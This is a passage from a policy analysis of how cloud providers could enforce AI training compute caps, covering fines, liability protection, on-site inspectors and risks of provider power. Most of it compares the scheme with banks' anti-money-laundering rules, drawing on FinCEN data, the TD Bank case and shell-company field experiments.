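If OpenAI paid Microsoft $40 billion a year, the rate of the latest quarter, Microsoft would keep $26 billion before other costs at the 65% gross margin it reported for its cloud business as a whole. If refusing one run carried a 10% chance of losing a year of this business, the expected loss would be $2.6 billion. If Microsoft had a 50% chance of being caught allowing the run, the fine would have to exceed $5.2 billion to outweigh that loss. OpenAI's business may well have a lower margin than the rest of Microsoft's cloud, which would reduce both the expected loss and the fine needed.

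The maximum fine in the 2024 US cloud proposal is up to $960 million for a run of 10^26 FLOP. That is less than a fifth of what this example requires, because the fine is based on the value of one job and excludes the customer's other purchases. A better formula would use the provider's total annual revenue from the customer.

Large fines work less well against small companies. A neocloud that has pledged most of its assets to lenders can't pay $5 billion, and its owners lose no more from a fine that size than from a smaller one that also bankrupts the company. Suspending its right to operate, or holding its executives personally responsible, would be a more credible threat.

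#### Protection from customers' lawsuits

A provider that wrongly suspends a $100 million training run could owe its customer far more than the price of the compute, since the customer may fall months behind its competitors. The provider needs to know that it won't be liable if it followed the rules in good faith.

Some US and EU laws already give such protection. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis for the proposed duties concerning foreign cloud customers, protects people who act in good faith under it. The Defense Production Act protects companies from damages for complying with orders under it. EU sanctions rules protect those who freeze assets in good faith, unless they were negligent. A new law on training limits would need to include similar protection for providers in their dealings with domestic customers.

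Giving providers complete immunity would be a mistake, because a provider could then suspend a rival without risking liability. The law could protect a provider fully when it carries out a regulator's written order, but only for a few days when it acts on its own suspicion. It could also require the regulator to compensate a customer who turns out to be innocent, so that neither the provider nor the customer bears the loss from a classifier's mistake.

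#### The same duty for everyone

If one provider enforces a cap and its competitors don't, it loses customers without preventing any training. Parler found another host, and OpenAI found other suppliers when Microsoft would not provide all the compute it wanted. If every provider has the same duty to enforce the cap, developers can't threaten to switch, at least among the six to nine companies outside China that could host the largest runs.

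The duty also has to cover chips that developers own or lease, or strict enforcement would simply encourage the richest customers to stop renting.

Insuring providers against empty data centres would also help. To support its customer CoreWeave, Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy any capacity that CoreWeave fails to sell until April 2032, in a deal initially worth $6.3 billion. A government could make a similar promise to a provider that loses a tenant by obeying the law, and would rarely have to pay while chips are scarce.

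#### Inspectors on site

An outside inspector would most directly address the conflict between competitors. Google would supply the readings, and an inspector with no stake in Gemini or Claude would interpret them. The inspector could also check DeepMind's jobs in the same building, so Anthropic would know that Google's models faced the same test.

American nuclear regulation offers a model for inspecting data centres. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They work there every day, have free access to the site, and move on after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the staff. Data centres are harder to inspect in one respect. An engineer can see whether a pump works, but finding out what is running in a data centre requires access to logs, and probably to some of the customer's code.

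Inspectors would also make fines more effective. In the example above, raising the chance of being caught from 50% to 90% would lower the necessary fine from $5.2 billion to $2.9 billion.

### The case against giving providers this power

Some of the strongest criticism of providers for dropping customers has come from inside the industry. In August 2017, Cloudflare, which protects websites from attack, dropped the neo-Nazi site the Daily Stormer. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told staff he had made the decision in a bad mood, and added, "No one should have that power." In 2022, more than 50 civil-liberties and digital-rights groups similarly argued that companies deep in the internet's infrastructure should generally not police what their customers say.

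Their main concern is speech, and a training cap would leave less to a provider's taste than a rule against violent or hateful posts. A legislature would set the number, and a court could check it. But the provider would still have to decide whether a customer's jobs belonged to one run and whether its explanation was good enough, and providers make serious mistakes even in simpler cases:

- In 2021, Google closed a father's account after its software flagged photographs of his small son as child abuse. He had taken them for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore the account, the New York Times reported in 2022.
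- In May 2024, Google Cloud accidentally deleted the systems of UniSuper, an Australian pension fund with more than 600,000 members. Google staff had left one setting blank when they created the service a year earlier. Members could not reach their accounts online for about a week, and UniSuper recovered partly because it kept copies with another company.
- Nayara lost its email for eight days over a reading of European law that Microsoft then dropped, at least in practice.

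UniSuper's case was an accident rather than enforcement, but it shows how much damage a provider can do to a large customer in a moment. An emergency stop for training should therefore pause the chips and preserve the files.

A government can also use a provider's power for its own ends. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court as a whole, but many European officials took the episode as a warning. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

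Providers have responded by promising to make cut-offs harder. In April 2025, Microsoft said it would go to court against any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe, and offered to write this into its contracts with European governments. By July 2026, Microsoft was also selling AI services that run in "customer-controlled, and fully disconnected environments". A provider presumably can't meter or switch off a machine that has no connection to it. Customers buy these products largely for protection against foreign governments, but the same protection would help a developer planning a forbidden training run.

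## What banks' duty to know their customers has achieved

Egan and Heim modelled their cloud scheme on the rules that require banks to identify customers and report suspicious activity. The United States began building those rules in 1970, so there is half a century of evidence on how well they work. Investigators use the banks' records constantly. But authorities recover perhaps 1% of criminal money, possibly much less, and nobody has shown that the rules substantially reduce any kind of crime. This evidence matters for export controls and for a training cap because both require a provider to find out who its customer really is.

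### What a bank has to do

The main American law is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body founded in 1989, sets similar standards for most of the world. In the United States the system works roughly like this:

1. The bank identifies each new customer and, if the customer is a company, asks who owns or controls it.
2. Software compares the customer's transactions with patterns that suggest crime and raises an alert when one fits.
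3. Staff review the alert. If they find a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, the bank generally has to file a suspicious-activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury.
4. The bank also reports any customer who moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, suspicious or not. It adds up smaller transactions at different branches to catch split deposits.

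Regulators can fine a bank that neglects these duties, and prosecutors can charge it with a crime.

Banks' duties to know their customers are mostly duties to report suspicious activity. A bank may keep a customer it has reported, and it must not tell the customer about the report. It must block payments to people under sanctions, but it identifies them from a list of names. Cloud providers would have no such list, because nobody can name in advance the companies that will exceed a training cap.

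### How investigators use the reports

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), about 335,000 banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports and 21.5 million cash reports that year. Officials searched the database 63.9 million times.

Investigators never open most cash transaction reports. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted roughly 167 million reports in the ten years to 2023. Law enforcement agencies opened about 5.4% of them in FinCEN's search system, according to Reg Report's *Report recommends raising threshold for filing cash transaction reports* (2024). The $10,000 threshold has not changed since 1972, and adjusting it for inflation would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% a year. A fixed compute threshold would similarly cover more customers as chips get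 cheaper.

Suspicious-activity reports do somewhat better. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large banks, found that participating banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed 640,000 suspicious-activity reports. At the median bank that tracked follow-ups, investigators followed up on 4% of the reports. If that rate held for all the banks, about one alert in 600 led to a follow-up. The survey probably understates how useful the reports are, since an investigator can read one in the database without contacting the bank.

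The best figures on criminal cases come from the US tax agency's investigators. Of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025, 11.7% began with a bank's report, and almost 89% had at least one report about the main suspect (IRS, 2026). The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because banks file so many cash reports that investigators would also find some about many honest shopkeepers, and the agency gives no comparison group.

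*28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the reports mainly help once the police already suspect someone, and that by then the police could get a warrant. Anthony estimates that the tax agency opened about 2,600 criminal investigations in 2025. Roughly 300 of them (11.7%) began with one of the year's 28.7 million reports of all kinds. That covers only one agency, and the FBI doesn't publish a comparable number. But the pattern is plausible, and it is a problem for a training cap, because a provider's records could help an investigator reconstruct a forbidden run when the developer already has the model.

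A fuller assessment is impossible because the US government doesn't collect the data. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) found no comprehensive figures on the outcomes of laundering investigations, and found that only 2% to 10% of the people FinCEN surveyed about its services between 2018 and 2022 had replied. The Justice Department began work on a common database, but in July 2025 it closed the organisation building the database. To find out whether a compute scheme worked, a government would have to decide what to count before the scheme started.

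The costs are also uncertain. Anthony cites an estimate of $59 billion a year for financial institutions, but it comes from LexisNexis, which sells compliance services. Banks told the Bank Policy Institute that each suspicious-activity report takes them 21.41 hours on average, while FinCEN estimates 1.98, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. Banks have a reason to exaggerate, but a tenfold gap makes the 20 minutes that BIS allowed for a cloud company's report on a training run look even less realistic.

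### How much criminal money the authorities recover

The usual estimates of how much criminal money authorities intercept are very low. The United Nations estimated that criminals may have laundered $1.6 trillion in 2009 and that authorities seized or froze "much less than one per cent" of illicit flows (UN News, 2011). *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (Marginal Revolution, 2021) quotes Pol, a critic of the system, who put the recovered share at 0.1%, or $3 billion out of $3 trillion a year, and compliance costs at more than $300 billion.

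Europol's *Criminal Asset Recovery in the EU* (2016) is the most useful estimate to examine because it explains its method. Europol, the EU's police agency, asked national offices how much they had frozen each year from 2010 to 2014, and 21 offices gave figures. For each year it left out the highest and lowest answers and averaged the rest, which gave €96.3 million per country, or 0.018% of the average respondent's GDP. The same percentage of the whole EU's GDP is €2.4 billion a year. Researchers at the Transcrime institute had estimated the income of illegal markets in the EU at €110 billion, so authorities were freezing about 2.2% of it. Courts finally confiscated about half of the frozen amount, or 1.1% of the illegal income.

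Both halves of this fraction are uncertain. Europol left out the highest answer, which was between €4.4 billion and €9.1 billion every year, more than its final estimate for the entire EU. Including it would raise the frozen share to between 6% and 9%, depending on the year. On the other hand, the United Nations put criminal income at 3.6% of world GDP, four times the share that Transcrime's figure implies for Europe. Using the UN's percentage for Europe would lower the confiscated share from 1.1% to about 0.25%. Europol warns that many estimates of criminal income are "mythical numbers". A more recent EU working paper puts the income of organised crime at €139 billion or more and the confiscated share below 2%, according to Agence Europe's *European ministers make better recovery of criminal assets a priority*.

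Recovered money may also be the wrong measure. The rules might deter crime by making its profits harder to enjoy, which these percentages would not show. The percentages also include some assets that police found without any help from a bank. Pol (2020), in *Anti-money laundering*, concedes that the data are too poor for definitive findings.

Evidence on crime itself would be more conclusive, but there is little of it. Levi (2020), in *Evaluating the Control of Money Laundering and Its Underlying Offences*, reviewed three decades of policy and concluded that nobody could yet show a substantial reduction in any type of crime. Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025), in *No Country for Dirty Money?*, found that FATF's assessments of countries increased detection of money laundering by 31% but had no measurable effect on drug trafficking, human trafficking or fraud. El Khoury (2026), a lawyer at the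 International Monetary Fund, still puts illicit finance at roughly 2% to 5% of world GDP in the review *Dirty Money and Policy Gaps*. The fund was already using that range in 1998, and it is too wide to reveal a trend.

So the system has probably failed to stop most laundering, but the popular "99% failure" figure is much less solid than it sounds.

### Asking for an anonymous company

Field experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researchers know exactly how many suspicious requests they made. In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested firms that set up companies for customers. International standards require these firms to establish who the customer is. Posing as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially, the researchers sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in 182 countries. 48% of the replies did not ask for proper identification,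 and 22% did not ask for any.

The team also varied the emails at random. Firms complied less often when the customer offered to pay a premium, according to *Results from the First International Field Experiment on Corporate Transparency* (American Journal of Political Science, 2014). When an email hinted at terrorism or mentioned the US tax agency, fewer firms offered an anonymous company, but fewer also asked for the right documents. Presumably more of them didn't answer, which protects the firm but leaves the customer free to try another.

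Firms in tax havens followed the rules significantly more often than firms in rich countries. *Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) reports the same result from 1,639 firms in 176 countries. This may be because rich countries had spent years pressing tax havens to adopt these standards. If so, a government that wants other countries' cloud companies to check their customers should not assume that its own already do.

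The original experiment dates back to 2011 and 2012. The researchers only exchanged emails with the firms, so some might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. A regulator could still copy the method cheaply by having an official pose as a front company, ask each provider for 20,000 chips and record what its sales team asks. Offering a price well above the market rate would test the most worrying result.

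### TD Bank

A bank can have a full set of procedures and hardly use them. In October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to violating the Bank Secrecy Act. The IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024) describes what the bank admitted.

From January 2018 to April 2024, TD's software did not monitor 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion. It skipped most cheques and all domestic transfers through the automated system that handles payrolls and bills. The bank added no new detection patterns from at least 2014 until late 2022, even when it introduced new services such as Zelle, a way to send money by phone. It also told branches to stop filing internal reports on certain suspicious customers. More than $5 billion moved through accounts it had already decided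 to close.

Senior executives enforced what TD called a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not to rise from year to year, although profits and risks did. To stay within budget, the bank postponed or cancelled improvements to its monitoring, even though its own auditors and its federal regulators had repeatedly pointed out the problems.

Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD between 2019 and 2023. One deposited over $470 million in cash into accounts in other people's names and gave employees more than $57,000 in gift cards to keep processing it. In the second, a jewellery business moved nearly $120 million through shell companies' accounts before TD reported it. In the third, five employees issued dozens of bank cards to launderers, who withdrew the money from cash machines in Colombia. Staff could see that something was wrong, and one manager emailed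 another, "You guys really need to shut this down LOL" (Fortune, 2024).

TD paid about $3.1 billion, including $1.89 billion to the Justice Department, and had to accept an independent monitor for three years. A federal regulator also limited the size of its American business, a rare step, according to *NJ's TD Bank pleads guilty to US charges*. TD paid more than four times what the three networks had moved, but the penalties came ten years after the failures began.

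The gap between what inspectors knew and what they enforced is the most troubling part for a cloud regulator. TD's supervisors were not unusually lax in finding faults. GAO found in a 2020 report that examiners cited about 23% of the banks they supervised for violations each year. Most of those violations were minor, and when citations are that common, a bank can start to treat them as routine.

### The end of ownership reports by American companies

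To check who owns a company, a bank or cloud provider needs a record to compare with the customer's answers. Congress tried to create one in 2021 with the Corporate Transparency Act, which required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to FinCEN. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies. On 11 August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and announced that it would delete the information Americans had already supplied (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The rule took effect three days later (Bisanz, Resnikoff and Barganz, *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*, 2026).

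The Treasury called the reports a burden on millions of law-abiding business owners. Foreign companies registered to do business in the United States still have to name their foreign owners. But a company formed in Delaware counts as American even if its parent is in Shanghai, so a foreign customer who wants to rent chips can avoid the register by setting up a Delaware company.

The rule does not change banks' duty to ask customers who owns them. The Act also remains law, and Butler Snow's *FinCEN Finalizes Changes to the Corporate Transparency Act* (2026) says domestic reporting may not be over. For now, though, a provider that wants to know who is behind an American start-up has no national register to consult. The lack of a register would especially hurt a training cap, because most frontier developers are American.

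### How far the comparison holds

| | Banks | Cloud companies under a training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses with the duty | about 335,000 filers | six to nine outside China for a 10^27 FLOP run, far more for lower caps |
| Cases to examine | 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports a year | from a few dozen large jobs to thousands, depending on the cap |
| Size of a case | about $12,000 for the median cash report in US tax investigations | $115 million to $480 million for 10^26 FLOP |
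| Time to act | often minutes or days | usually weeks or months |
| What makes it illegal | where the money came from | how much compute one model used |
| If the check fails | authorities may still seize the money | the developer has a model it can copy |

Cloud companies can afford much more careful checks. Spending 1,000 hours checking one customer, at $100 an hour, would cost a provider less than 0.1% of the price of the cheapest 10^26 FLOP training run. The same check would add 2% to 9% to the price of a 10^24 FLOP run, and the provider would have to repeat it for many more customers.

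Authorities also do far better than the usual 1% when fraud victims report a theft quickly. In fiscal 2025 FinCEN's Rapid Response Program received reports of $362.6 million in stolen money, and its partners froze half of it. These are selected cases in which somebody knew exactly which payment to look for, but they show that speed and a specific target help a great deal. A regulator would have much longer to act on a month-long training run than on a bank transfer.

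The most important difference between banks and cloud companies is what they have to judge. A bank has to guess whether money came from a crime committed elsewhere, because criminal proceeds look the same as legal money. A cloud company has the narrower task of judging how large a training run is, and its billing records already contain much of that information.

Banks also have customers who spread their business across several institutions, and their experience suggests that voluntary information sharing is not enough. American law lets banks exchange information about suspected laundering, and over 7,200 institutions have signed up to do so. Yet only about 65,000 (1.4%) of the 4.8 million suspicious-activity reports in fiscal 2025 mentioned such an exchange. Compulsory requests work better. Investigators with credible evidence against someone can use FinCEN to ask thousands of institutions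 at once whether they hold an account for that person. In fiscal 2025 they submitted the names of 6,883 people and companies and got 64,259 matches, an average of more than nine each. A compute regulator could send the same kind of request to every provider and add up the answers, though it would still need a reason to suspect the customer.

Heavy penalties lead banks to close the accounts of whole groups of customers, including charities and businesses in poor countries, because checking them costs more than they bring in. Levi notes that international institutions recognise this "de-risking" as a problem. A cloud company facing billion-dollar fines might likewise turn away small laboratories with foreign investors, and those laboratories would have little power to object.

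A training cap is harder to enforce than the banking rules. Money laundering does harm roughly in proportion to its volume, so catching even a tenth of it would do some good. But if the purpose of a cap is to prevent any dangerous model from being trained, one missed run may defeat it. With the 20 violations a year and the 95% detection rate assumed earlier, the chance of catching all 20 is only 36%. Raising that chance to 90% would require a detection rate of about 99.5%, and no part of the banking system comes close to that.

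Banks and cloud providers also differ in how much they depend on a single customer. Banks seldom do. The $670 million that the three networks moved through TD equals about 0.004% of the transactions the bank left unmonitored, and TD could have dropped all three with a negligible loss of business. It kept them mainly to save the cost of monitoring. Microsoft would have to apply the same scrutiny to a customer that brings in 11% of its revenue.
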